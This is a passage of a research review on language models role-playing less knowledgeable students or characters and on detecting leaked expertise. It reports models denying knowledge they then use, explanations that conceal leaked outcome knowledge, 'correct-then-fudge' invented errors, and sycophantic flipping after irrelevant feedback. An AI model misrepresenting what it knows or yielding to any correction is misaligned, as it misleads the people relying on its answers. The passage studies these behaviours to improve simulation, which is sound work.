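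The split into F and S assumes that good and bad facts affect ratings equally strongly, and the results for household chemicals give some reason to doubt this. If F measured familiarity, its negative value would mean that recognising a product made it seem less safe. A simpler explanation is that a known hazard affects a safety rating about twice as much as a known merit, which would produce the same numbers even if familiarity had no effect.

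The result also depends on how well the invented twins match the real items. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk still knows what a husk is, and might reasonably trust it more than a "humb". An ignorant character is allowed to guess from the name in this way. The names do seem to carry such hints, since the models, when not playing a character, rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones.

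Lee and colleagues screened the twins with the same models they tested, discarding 697 of 1,158 candidates because at least one model claimed to recognise them. This screening can't catch a name that a model says it doesn't know but still associates with something. Each item also had only one twin, so an odd name could distort that item's result. The most useful addition would be ratings from people who have heard of neither item. If these people also preferred psyllium husk by about a third of a point, the models' ratings would be what a survey designer wants.

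### Keeping some skills and suppressing others

A simulated pupil usually has to lack a skill, and the limits of a skill are often unclear. Someone who is weak at fractions, for example, may still solve some fraction problems. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) tests whether a prompt can suppress chosen mathematical skills and leave others intact.

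They described each pupil with a list of ones and zeros. For fourth-grade maths, the four entries stood for measurement, whole numbers, fractions and algebraic operations, so (1, 0, 0, 1) meant a pupil who had kept the first and last skills and lost the two in between. They tested all 16 such profiles, and eight more for three fifth-grade skills, with 100 multiple-choice questions per grade. To measure how well a model matched a profile, they used the root mean squared error,

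RMSE = √[(1/K) Σ (kᵢ − aᵢ)²]

where K is the number of skills, kᵢ is 1 for a skill the pupil has and 0 for one the pupil lacks, and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that skill. A score of zero is a perfect match.

Prompts that contained only instructions or only examples produced errors between 0.46 and 0.59. Combining the two lowered the error to 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth grade. With the profile (1, 0, 0, 1), Claude's scores fell sharply on the two suppressed skills, but it still got 85 percent of measurement questions and 79 percent of algebra questions right, so it was not just doing worse at everything. Models differed considerably, and DeepSeek kept much more of the skills it was supposed to lack.

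Claude's strongest results are suspicious because they are far below chance. Its accuracy on suppressed skills fell to 7.6 percent of its normal level in fourth grade and 16.2 percent in fifth grade. Each question had four options, so a pupil who guessed would get about 25 percent right. On fourth-grade fractions, Claude got none right. These scores suggest that it often identified the correct answer and avoided it. The prompts encouraged this by asking for "consistent mistakes" on suppressed skills. A real misconception can also lead a pupil to the same wrong option repeatedly, but Apartsin and colleagues did not give the models particular misconceptions to follow.

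Their measure rewards such avoidance. Suppose a pupil has two of the four skills, answers every question on those correctly, and guesses on the rest. This would be a perfect simulation of someone who lacks two skills, but its error would be

√[(0² + 0² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 4] ≈ 0.18,

more than twice the average for the combined prompt in fourth grade. A better target for a missing skill would be the accuracy of real pupils who lack it, including their lucky guesses.

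*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a way to allow occasional correct answers. A second model estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method, and accepts an answer that uses it with that probability. Otherwise, it prompts the first model to try again without that fact or method. The researchers were still exploring the idea, which depends on the second model's estimates being right. The retry would also again tell the first model to ignore something it learned in training.

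### What characters report, write and do

Asking a character what it knows mainly tests whether the model understands the role. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing 40 real and fictional characters whether they knew of things outside their time or world. In separate conversations, they asked factual questions about the same things, which the models should have declined to answer. GPT-4o correctly denied knowledge 91.3 percent of the time but declined only 18.9 percent of the factual questions. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 (86.9 and 45.2 percent) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (94.0 and 64.4 percent). The multiple-choice format may have encouraged the models to answer. Even so, models often answered questions about things they had correctly denied knowing.

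For questions about people and characters from other worlds, Han and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 denied knowing someone in one conversation and picked the correct fact about them in another. In 510 of these, it also answered a factual question about that person correctly when it played them.

A model's reasoning can reveal knowledge that the model denies having. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was supposed to know nothing of events after January 2023, whether any new country would join NATO that year. It gave a probability of 100 percent and wrote that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified the application. Such open violations were rare. An automated check found no reference to later events in about 98 percent of the explanations. The check agreed with human annotators on 94 percent of a small sample.

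The few explanations it flagged cannot account for the gap in the scores. Even if leakage had improved the score of every flagged forecast from an uninformed 0.25 to a perfect zero, the average would have changed by less than 0.005, while the gap was at least 0.07. Unless the gap comes from harder questions, most of the leakage must therefore occur in forecasts whose explanations show no sign of it. In a possible example from Eliseev and Seleznev, Kimi-K2 justified its forecast for May 2006 entirely with economic experience from before 2002, yet predicted the actual interest rate of 5.0 percent. A reader could not tell from the explanation whether this was leakage or luck.

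*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter check that splits an explanation into claims, looks for the date each became known, and allows only verified claims into the forecast. This should catch statements like the one about Turkey and Hungary. But if a language model then turns the verified claims into a probability, what it remembers about the outcome could still influence how it weighs them.

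In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt with the cutoff instruction slightly widened the gap, to 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for reasoning models. The reasoning models also gave slightly cleaner explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that training taught these models to construct acceptable arguments for answers they had already learned. That is possible, but the experiment included only three reasoning models, and they may have memorized more outcomes.

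DeepSeek-R1 is one of those three, and it was also the most successful model on the causal questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* On those questions, a model can work out from the usual four-year cycle that the Olympics should take place in 2020, and give that answer regardless of what it remembers. It can't derive a forecast this way, so it has to judge how likely an event would have seemed, and it may be unable to tell how far its memory has shifted that judgement.

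Behaviour is therefore the best evidence of hidden influence, but only with a good comparison, because a result can have other causes. Later questions may be harder, an invented product may have a less trustworthy name, or a developer may have asked for a score below chance. The ideal comparison is with an otherwise identical model that never learned the information, which is one reason some researchers train models only on older text.

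## Telling leaked expertise apart from ordinary error

Developers rarely have an identical model that never learned to borrow in subtraction, so they look for leakage in the simulated pupil's answers. A correct answer suggests leakage, although real pupils sometimes get a problem right by luck. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model can use knowledge the pupil lacks to produce the expected mistake.

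### Different routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose a simulated pupil writes 63 for 182 − 125. The model may be applying the smaller-from-larger rule, or playing a pupil who can borrow but misread the ones column this once. Or it may have worked out 57 and then chosen 63 because the pupil is supposed to be wrong.

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a model solving a problem and then inventing an error. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 maths problems, each with a wrong answer, and asked it to write the working of a seventh-grader who had reached that answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package must have held 10 spoons, but the student's answer was 4. The model set up the right equation, reached 10, and then subtracted 6 on the grounds that Julia had used 3 of her spoons.

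Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". They had a second model rate 26,584 pieces of working for realism, and it gave 23.8 percent the lowest score. That score also covered working with broken arithmetic, so the share with a fudged ending is probably smaller. The setup may have encouraged fudging. The prompt gave the first model both the correct answer and the wrong one it had to reach, and banned words like "wait" and "actually" that might have shown the model changing course.

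One way to check the working is to hide the final answer and have a model continue from what is left. If the error is in the working, the continuation should end at the same wrong answer. Only 42.9 percent of the working passed this check, although 67.3 percent had received the top score for realism, so working can look convincing without leading to the mistake it is meant to explain. However, the model that Ikram and colleagues trained to do the check recovered the student's answer only 70.2 percent of the time on their test data, so failing the check doesn't prove that the error was forced.

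Even when working passes, the misconception behind it may be uncertain. Among questions with at least one usable piece of working, 52.6 percent had two or more that another model classified as reaching the same wrong answer through different misconceptions.

### Slips, lucky guesses and deliberate mistakes

Tutoring software has long had to infer from right and wrong answers whether a pupil has a skill. Many systems use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s that updates, after each answer, the probability that the pupil has the skill. The method allows for two kinds of misleading answer. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) defines the *slip* parameter, S, as the probability that a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly, and the *guess* parameter, G, as the probability that a pupil who lacks it answers correctly.

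*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) sets out the update. If L is the probability, before the answer, that the pupil has the skill, then after a correct answer it becomes

L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and after a wrong answer it becomes

LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)].

Suppose L is 0.5, S is 0.1 and G is 0.2. A correct answer raises the probability to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. The full method then accounts for the chance that the pupil learned the skill from doing the problem.

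This works because people who have a skill normally use it. *StanBKT* (2026), a program for fitting knowledge-tracing models, caps the guess and slip probabilities at 0.5 because the fitted model may otherwise give an absurd explanation. Suppose a pupil gets 2 percent of borrowing problems right. She may lack the skill and guess correctly 2 percent of the time, or she may have it and slip 98 percent of the time. Her record of answers fits both explanations equally well. The second is implausible for a child, but it accurately describes a language model that works out every answer and then changes it. Standard knowledge tracing would therefore classify that language model as unable to borrow.

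### What ten answers can show

Recording which wrong answer the pupil gives helps tell leaked expertise from ordinary error. In an invented example, a true learner with the smaller-from-larger misconception gives the misconception answer on 90 percent of borrowing problems, another wrong answer on 8 percent and the right answer on 2 percent. A leaky simulator behaves like this learner on 80 percent of problems and leaks on the other 20 percent. Its leaks may produce correct answers, or invented errors when the model identifies the right answer and avoids it.

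| | Misconception answer | Other wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True learner | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Simulator that leaks correct answers | 72% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Simulator that leaks invented errors | 72% | 26.4% | 1.6% |

The 72 percent is 0.8 × 90 percent, and the 21.6 percent is 0.8 × 2 percent plus the 20 percent of leaks.

Now suppose a simulated pupil gives the misconception answer on 8 problems out of 10. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this result is for a leaky simulator and for a true learner. If the answers are independent, the ratio for the whole test is the product of the ratios for each answer. When the other two answers are correct and leaks produce correct answers, it is

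(0.72/0.90)⁸ × (0.216/0.02)² ≈ 0.168 × 116.6 ≈ 20.

The result is about 20 times as probable if the simulator leaks. When the other two answers are wrong in some different way and leaks produce invented errors, the ratio is

(0.72/0.90)⁸ × (0.264/0.08)² ≈ 0.168 × 10.9 ≈ 1.8,

which is hardly evidence at all. True learners make other mistakes fairly often but rarely get these problems right, so a correct answer is much more revealing.

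A researcher who only counts departures from the misconception answer loses this information. The chance of a departure is 10 percent for the learner and 28 percent for either simulator, so 8 misconception answers in 10 give

(0.72/0.90)⁸ × (0.28/0.10)² ≈ 1.3.

With 80 in 100, the ratio is this figure (1.315 before rounding) raised to the tenth power, or about 15. Counting over 100 problems therefore provides less evidence than 10 problems did when both departures were correct answers.

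The probability that a simulator leaks depends on both the test's likelihood ratio and how common leaking simulators are. If 1 in 10 simulators leaks, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of 69 percent, while a ratio of 1.8 raises the probability to only 17 percent.

The result also depends heavily on how often real pupils get these problems right. If 5 percent of their answers were correct and 5 percent were other wrong answers, the ratio of 20 would fall to about 4. The kind of leak the researcher tests for matters too. Two correct answers are evidence against the hypothesis that the simulator leaks only invented errors, with a ratio of about 0.11.

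Experiments suggest that the kind of leak varies by model and task. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) told 13 models to answer questions about short Python programs as a student with a given misconception would. One program checks whether a list is empty before looking at its first item. Because the list is empty, Python skips the second step, but a novice who believes that Python always carries out both steps expects an error. Ikram and colleagues told models to continue a student's flawed working without correcting it. The table shows some results from both studies.

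| Task | Model | Misconception or student's answer | Other wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a named misconception | Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| | Qwen3-30B | 86.7% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 45.0% | 1.7% | 53.3% |
| Continue flawed working | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 8.0% | 70.4% |
| | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 50.6% | 29.1% | 20.3% |

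In the Python study, when models departed from the misconception, they mostly gave the correct answer. Qwen3-Coder, a model trained specifically for programming, would start from the misconception and then switch partway through its reasoning to solving the question properly. But half of the 60 questions were true-or-false, so any departure on those had to be the correct answer. A model could also get the misconception answer to a true-or-false question by working out the right answer and reversing it. Opus 5 can't have relied only on reversal, because it departed from the misconception on just two questions and so must have chosen a misconception answer on at least 28 of the 30 four-option questions.

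Opus 4.6 did much worse at continuing flawed working, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of the gap comes from the newer model. Yeltekin and Bauer named the misconception, while Ikram and colleagues had models infer it from a few lines. Some correct answers in the second task may not be leaks, because the visible working may have stopped before the mistake. Some of gpt-oss-20b's other wrong answers may come from trouble following the working. Still, a test that counts only correct answers as failures would probably miss more of gpt-oss-20b's failures than of Opus 4.6's.

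### Repeated samples, paraphrases and new numbers

A researcher can ask a simulated pupil the same question a hundred times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a child. Repeated sampling shows whether 63 is the model's usual answer or a chance result, but not whether the model would apply the rule to other problems. Ten answers to each of ten problems also can't replace answers to a hundred different problems. If the model always gives the same answer to a given problem, asking ten times adds nothing to asking once, and the ratio in the counting example stays at 1.3 instead of rising to 15.

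Paraphrases keep the numbers and change the wording. If the pupil answers 63 to "182 − 125" but 57 to the same problem told as a story about apples, that would contradict a declaration that it takes the smaller digit from the larger whenever it subtracts. But children may also do better with apples than with columns of digits, so the declaration should specify whether the misconception extends to word problems.

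Isomorphic items are harder to pass because the wrong answer changes with the numbers. A model that has only learned that 63 is a typical mistake on 182 − 125 cannot use that to produce 56 for 391 − 347 or 133 for 273 − 146. Adding problems without borrowing, such as 187 − 125, helps catch a model that simply avoids correct answers.

A capable model may still pass all of these tests by working out both the correct answer to each problem and the answer the misconception would produce, then writing the second. Passing therefore shows only that the model applies its declared rule reliably, which may be all a trainee teacher needs.

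Failing the tests is not conclusive either, because real misconceptions can be unstable. In *On the Representation of Procedures in Repair Theory* (1983), VanLehn describes a third-grader who solved four problems with simple borrowing, then missed two that required borrowing from a zero, making a different systematic error on each. VanLehn attributes this to the pupil getting stuck at the same step both times and improvising two ways around it.

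On 207 − 169, where the correct answer is 38, four such improvisations give four different answers:

- 42, if the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in the ones column
- 40, if the pupil writes 0 in the ones column
- 48, if the pupil adds ten to the 7 but leaves the 0 as it is
- 58, if the pupil adds ten to the 7 and changes the 0 to a 1

A simulated pupil that wrote 42 and later made the error behind 48 would fail a strict consistency test, although a real child did something very similar. It would be better to declare the gap in the pupil's knowledge, here borrowing from a zero, and list the errors it could cause. An answer such as 31, which none of these errors produces, would then be stronger evidence of an invented mistake. Simulated pupils are known to make different errors from real ones. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), their most common wrong answer matched that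 of real pupils on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions.

Isolated questions may also miss leaks that occur in conversation. Xu and colleagues collected moments when a simulated pupil had leaked, then gave the teacher's last remark to five model configurations again, three times under each of four conditions. In the borrowing lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, broke the pupil's profile in 61.7 percent of replies when it received the remark as a single question. The rate was 90.0 percent when the instructions included the earlier conversation, 88.3 percent when the researchers replayed that conversation turn by turn, and 70.0 percent when the model generated the pupil's side of it afresh.

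Some of this rise may come from the choice of cases, since GPT-5.3-chat had already leaked after those conversations. But the single question produced the fewest violations in four of the five configurations. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason harder slightly reduced violations on single questions and slightly increased them in conversation. A simulated pupil that passes a test of single questions may therefore still leak knowledge in conversation.

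### Feedback that should not help

Another way to detect leakage is to check which feedback leads the pupil to correct its answer. If the feedback doesn't address the pupil's misconception but the pupil still finds the right answer, the knowledge probably came from the model. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan tested this with three kinds of feedback on the same wrong answer. *Targeted* feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different but plausible misconception on the same topic. *Generic* feedback is only a statement that the answer is wrong and a request to try again.

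They call a change to the correct answer a flip. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of replies that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A simulator scores 1 if it flips after all targeted feedback and never otherwise. It scores 0 if it always flips or never flips, so the score means little without the three rates.

On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B flipped after 91 percent of targeted feedback, 89 percent of misaligned feedback and 73 percent of generic feedback. Its score is

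0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10.

Even this low score overstates how well the model distinguished relevant from irrelevant advice. The formula can also be written as (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G), which here gives 0.02 + 0.08. The 0.08 reflects a tendency to flip more often after any detailed feedback, and only the 0.02 comes from whether the feedback addressed the right misconception.

The other scores were similar, ranging from 0.00 to 0.14 across seven open-weight models, two sets of problems and two prompts. The second prompt, which asked the student to consider whether the feedback related to their approach to the problem, made little difference. Five of the seven models flipped more than 90 percent of the time after every kind of feedback.

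The models usually explained the correction well instead of just agreeing with the teacher, and sometimes used ideas the teacher had not mentioned. In one example, a student had answered x = 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value cannot be negative. The misaligned feedback addressed only keeping the whole expression inside the bars, but the simulated student replied that it had forgotten that absolute values can't be negative. This reply is much clearer evidence of leakage than the flip alone, because that idea appeared nowhere in the feedback.

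A weakness of the experiment is that the prompt gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception. Several rules may explain one answer, as in the case of the teacher who misdiagnosed Max, so "misaligned" feedback might address the rule the model had in mind. A second version of the test partly answers this objection. It required models to explain their answer first, and the stronger ones often gave an explanation that fitted the intended misconception, but their scores remained low. Repeating the experiment with a full declaration in the prompt would still be useful.

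Do and colleagues also report that more capable models scored lower. But they measured capability by F_G, which the formula subtracts, so some of this relationship comes from the formula itself. They tested no leading proprietary models, and Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally broke the pupil's profile less often, so the best current models could score considerably higher.

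Training can raise the score a lot. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write example replies in which the student corrected their answer after targeted feedback, and otherwise defended it, kept it or became confused. After training on these examples, Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice questions from Eedi, an online maths platform. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.45 and 0.09, respectively. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other.

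The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour replies that earn more reward. After targeted feedback, a flip earned 1 point and a failure to flip lost 1. After the other kinds of feedback, a flip lost half a point and a failure to flip earned half a point. With equal numbers of each kind, the average reward is exactly two thirds of the SFS, so the training directly rewards a higher SFS. The training raised the SFS further, although Llama also flipped more often after misaligned feedback on the Eedi questions.

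These gains show that models can learn when a student should accept feedback, which is different from training a misconception into a model. They do not show that the trained models lost any knowledge. To score well, a model has to judge whether the feedback addresses the student's mistake, and knowing the correct method probably makes that easier.

### Whether real pupils would score highly

Do and colleagues tested no real pupils, and there seems to be no human baseline for the full score. Pupils might not score very highly. Some would miss the point of targeted feedback, which would lower F_T. Others would have made only a slip and might fix it once told the answer was wrong, which would raise F_G.

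*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, provides part of a baseline. It reports a trial on the Eedi platform with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor, then tried the same question again. They got it right 65.4 percent of the time after the hint and 91.2 percent after a chat with a human tutor. Guessing among the remaining answers would have been right 33.3 percent of the time.

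The trial included no misaligned or generic feedback, so its SFS cannot be calculated. If pupils given such feedback had only guessed among the remaining options, the score with written hints would have been 0.654 − 0.333, or about 0.32. The score would be lower if many pupils had fixed slips on their own, and higher if many had stuck to their first answer.

The hint result also suggests that the simulated students learn too easily. On Eedi questions, six of the seven models flipped their answers at least 90 percent of the time after targeted feedback, well above the pupils' 65.4 percent after a hint. The comparison is rough because the questions and hints differed, and the pupils' first mistakes presumably included slips as well as misconceptions.

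To establish a proper baseline, researchers would first use several problems to identify pupils with a particular misconception, then randomly assign each pupil one of the three kinds of feedback. They would have to correct any misleading advice afterwards, but the study need not be large or difficult. Without this baseline, developers have little reason to push the score towards 1. If real pupils corrected themselves after 65 percent of targeted, 35 percent of misaligned and 30 percent of generic feedback, their score would be about 0.33. A simulator with rates of 95, 5 and 5 percent would score 0.90 but would imitate them poorly. Developers should try to match each of the three rates instead.

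## Comparisons with real students and transcripts from teacher training

HACHIMI-II, by Jiang and colleagues, is one of the broadest comparisons of role-playing language models with real students, and it uses five datasets. Three contain answers to test questions: third-grade maths from China (60 pupils), maths questions from Eedi (480 pupils) and the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam (7,200 students). The other two contain tutoring conversations, one with human tutors and one with a language model as the tutor.

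### Role-played students who score alike

Jiang and colleagues ranked the real and simulated students separately by score, then averaged the score gaps between students of the same rank. Suppose three real students scored 20, 40 and 60 percent, and all three simulated students scored 80. The gaps would be 60, 40 and 20 points, which average 40. A simulation can therefore do badly on this measure by getting the overall level wrong or by making the students' scores too similar.

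The table gives these average gaps in percentage points for four methods, all using the same large model, Qwen3.5-397B.

| | Chinese maths | Eedi maths | Brazilian science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, real students | 83.1% | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| Average score, plain role-play | about 50% | about 59% | about 83% |
| Gap, plain role-play | 32.7 | 16.0 | 43.2 |
| Gap, role-play with written limits | 33.2 | 15.5 | 42.6 |
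| Gap, role-play with a learner profile | 34.0 | 11.9 | 40.9 |
| Gap, third-person prediction | 3.9 | 4.6 | 16.9 |

In plain role-play, the model saw only the question and could not tell one student from another, so its simulated students all scored about the same. The version with a learner profile is more informative because the model also received 20 or 30 of the student's earlier answers. On the Brazilian exam, the model still gave the weakest third of students an average of 78 percent and the strongest third 82 percent. The real averages were 22 and 61 percent.

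The written limits were an attempt to put Yuan and colleagues' epistemic state specification into a prompt. They restricted what the student could access, how deeply it could reason and how certain it could sound, and told the model to preserve the student's errors. On the Chinese data, the simulated student and the real one got the same result, right or wrong, on 53.3 percent of questions with the limits and 53.4 percent in plain role-play. The limits also made less than a percentage point of difference on the other two tests.

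This is good evidence that general instructions about a student's limits have little effect. It is weaker evidence about a declaration that names a particular wrong rule. In Yeltekin and Bauer's study of Python misconceptions, the best models followed a named misconception on more than 95 percent of questions.

Jiang and colleagues describe the failure of role-play as leakage of the model's competence. That fits the Brazilian exam, where the simulated students scored more than twice as high as the real ones. But leakage can't explain the results on the Chinese questions, where the simulated students scored over 30 points too low. The model probably used a rough estimate of how often a generic third-grader makes mistakes, and that estimate was wrong for these children. Even a model that could suppress its knowledge perfectly would still need information about what the pupils knew.

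Still, simulated students' scores are often too high and too similar. *Can Large Language Models Emulate Human Performance on Educational Assessments?* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with real fourth-graders who took an international maths test in 2011, and found both problems under several kinds of prompt. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national test, in which ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were.

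### Predicting the learner in the third person

The fourth method in the table asks the model to predict what a particular student will do, instead of asking it to be that student. Predicting a weak student's mistake lets the model use knowledge it would have to hold back if it were playing the student. For example, knowing how to calculate an average speed helps a teacher see where a child will go wrong.

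Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the average speed of a round trip between two towns 300 metres apart. A student walks out at 10 metres a minute and back at 15. The walk takes 30 minutes out and 20 minutes back, so the student covers 600 metres in 50 minutes, an average of 12 metres a minute.

The pupil in this example had answered 80 percent of 30 earlier questions correctly, but only 43 percent of the word problems. The method had four steps:

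1. The model described the pupil in the third person, combining this record with a similar profile from a collection of a million invented students.
2. It predicted how the pupil would handle the question. It expected the pupil to average the two speeds, which gives (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5.
3. A fixed set of rules turned the prediction into limits on the reply, such as a single step of reasoning and no more than three sentences.
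4. The model wrote a reply within those limits, with the answer 12.5. A check would have made it try again if it had broken them.

All three kinds of role-play answered 12. The real pupil got the question wrong, but the dataset records only whether each answer was correct, so we can't tell whether the pupil also wrote 12.5.

Third-person prediction brought the average scores close to the real ones on all three tests. It also ranked individual students fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.7, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. But on the Brazilian exam it exaggerated the differences between students, predicting 15 percent for the weakest third, who scored 22, and 68 percent for the strongest third, who scored 61.

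The method was much less impressive at predicting individual answers. On the Chinese questions, it matched the real result 75.2 percent of the time. A program that always predicted a correct answer would have matched it 83.1 percent of the time, because the pupils got that many right. The method did only slightly better than such a program on the Eedi questions (60.6 percent against 57.4 percent), and slightly better than one that always predicted an incorrect answer on the Brazilian exam (63.0 percent against 60.6 percent). These programs would be useless as simulated students, but the comparison shows that a simulation can get a group's scores right while often being wrong about which questions each student will miss.

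Other work suggests that this kind of prediction is difficult for language models. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students, includes a test in which all four open-weight models barely matched always predicting "correct". *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) found that specialised knowledge-tracing programs predicted students' next answers better than language models did.

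In the tutoring conversations, Jiang and colleagues looked at the turns where a real student made a mistake. Role-played students made no error in 82 to 93 percent of these turns. In one conversation, the tutor asked a student to multiply out 3(*n* − 4), and the student wrote 3*n* − 4. All the role-played versions gave the correct 3*n* − 12, while third-person prediction reproduced the student's mistake.

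To count such matches, a second language model labelled each error by the kind of knowledge involved, the stage of the solution where it occurred and its likely cause. Third-person prediction matched all three labels for 31.5 percent of real errors in conversations with human tutors and 56.5 percent in those with a language model as tutor. The best role-play results were 17.2 and 11.0 percent. The labels are broad, so two different wrong answers can share all three.

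The higher figure is also less impressive because a simulator that makes more errors will match more of the real ones. In the conversations with a language model as tutor, the predicted students made about 2.3 times as many errors as the real students, and only a third of those errors came where the real student had also made one. With human tutors, the predicted students made slightly fewer errors than the real students, and 61 percent came where the real student had also made one.

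The important step is the second one, predicting, before the model writes anything, whether and how the student will go wrong. When Jiang and colleagues removed this step but kept the third-person description of the learner, the average score on the Brazilian exam rose from 38.4 to 80.2 percent, almost as high as in role-play. The third person therefore does not seem to be what makes the method work.

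The method also has a narrower use than a role prompt because it needs a record of an actual learner, which a developer inventing a pupil like Raphael doesn't have. In the tests with conversations, the model always received the real conversation up to the reply it had to predict. If it had to continue from its own replies, one wrong prediction could affect everything that followed.

### Whether models know what students find difficult

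Without a student's record, a model has to rely on a general estimate of what people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested how well more than 20 models make this estimate, using questions whose difficulty had been measured with real test-takers. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, a US college admission test.

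The models first estimated how difficult each question was, with the correct answer shown. The average rank correlation with the real difficulty was only 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.41 for SAT maths. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the difficulty students experienced, so the models seem to misjudge difficulty in similar ways.

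Li and colleagues then asked for the estimates from the point of view of a weak, average or strong student. No single role helped consistently, but averaging the estimates from all the roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attributed this to random errors cancelling out, which seems right, since the individual roles were so unreliable.

The models also took the tests themselves, with and without a prompt to act as a weak student. The prompt typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent, and GPT-4.1's score on the verbal section rose from 88.8 to 91.5 percent. On the medical exam, more than 90 percent of the models correctly answered 70.4 percent of the questions in the hardest third for students.

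The prompts barely described a weak student, because the researchers wanted to see how the models would interpret the phrase. On Yuan and colleagues' scale, such a student is at E0, so the experiment doesn't show what a more detailed declaration could do. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, a developer who writes only "You are a weak student" should not expect much to change.

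Another approach is to use a model that really is less capable. Que, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* that one strong model can't represent every student, and they assign each student to a model of similar ability. A weaker model has less knowledge to suppress, but it may not fail on the same questions as a weak student, even if their scores match. When Li and colleagues ranked questions by how many models got them wrong, the correlation with human difficulty was between 0.13 and 0.39.

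### Deciding the answer before the model writes it

If language models are poor at making mistakes where a real student would, a separate program can decide when the simulated student fails. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, built such a system for 379 SAT algebra questions. They divided an algebra textbook into 864 pieces of knowledge, such as a definition or one step of a procedure, and listed the pieces that each question requires. They represented each simulated student as a list of 864 probabilities, one for each piece.

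For every piece that a question requires, the program makes a random draw to decide whether the student knows it. If the student does, a second draw gives a 5 percent chance of a slip. The student has to succeed at every step, so leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (0.95 × p₁) × (0.95 × p₂) × … × (0.95 × pₖ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the student knows step i, and k is the number of steps. If a question has three steps and the student has a 60 percent chance of knowing each one, this gives 0.57³, or about 19 percent. With a 90 percent chance for each step, it gives about 63 percent. Forgetting a definition doesn't count as a failed step in the final version, because An and colleagues reasoned that a student can often manage without one.

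The language model is used only after the program has chosen the answer. In one question, Alan's car travels 25 miles on a gallon of petrol, which costs $4, and he wants to spend $5 less each week. He must drive *m* fewer miles, where (4/25)*m* = 5. If the draw assigns the student an error in converting units, the program picks the option that inverts the fraction, (25/4)*m* = 5. The model then writes an explanation that leads to this answer.

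The table compares this method with several prompts, all given to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. It shows the percentage of questions that three kinds of simulated student answered correctly.

| Method | Near-expert | Average | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| List of skills, answering as the student | 100 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| List of skills, predicting as a teacher | 100 | 89.4 | 86.5 |
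| Answer decided outside the model | 85.2 | 57.8 | 44.1 |
| Same number of errors, placed at random | 85.9 | 57.8 | 44.6 |

Comparing the second and third rows tests third-person prediction fairly directly, because the model received the same kind of skill list in both. Predicting as a teacher lowered the struggling student's score by about 10 points, but the score was still far too high for someone who had not mastered most of the algebra. This fits the HACHIMI-II result, in which the third-person description was not enough by itself.

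Deciding the answer outside the model produced a much wider range of scores. Random errors did this just as well, so a realistic score is weak evidence of a realistic student. The methods differed in where the errors fell. For a student weak on the early chapters, the program's error rate was 21.7 points higher on questions testing the weak skill than on the others. The difference was 6.2 points with random errors and at most 1 point with the prompts.

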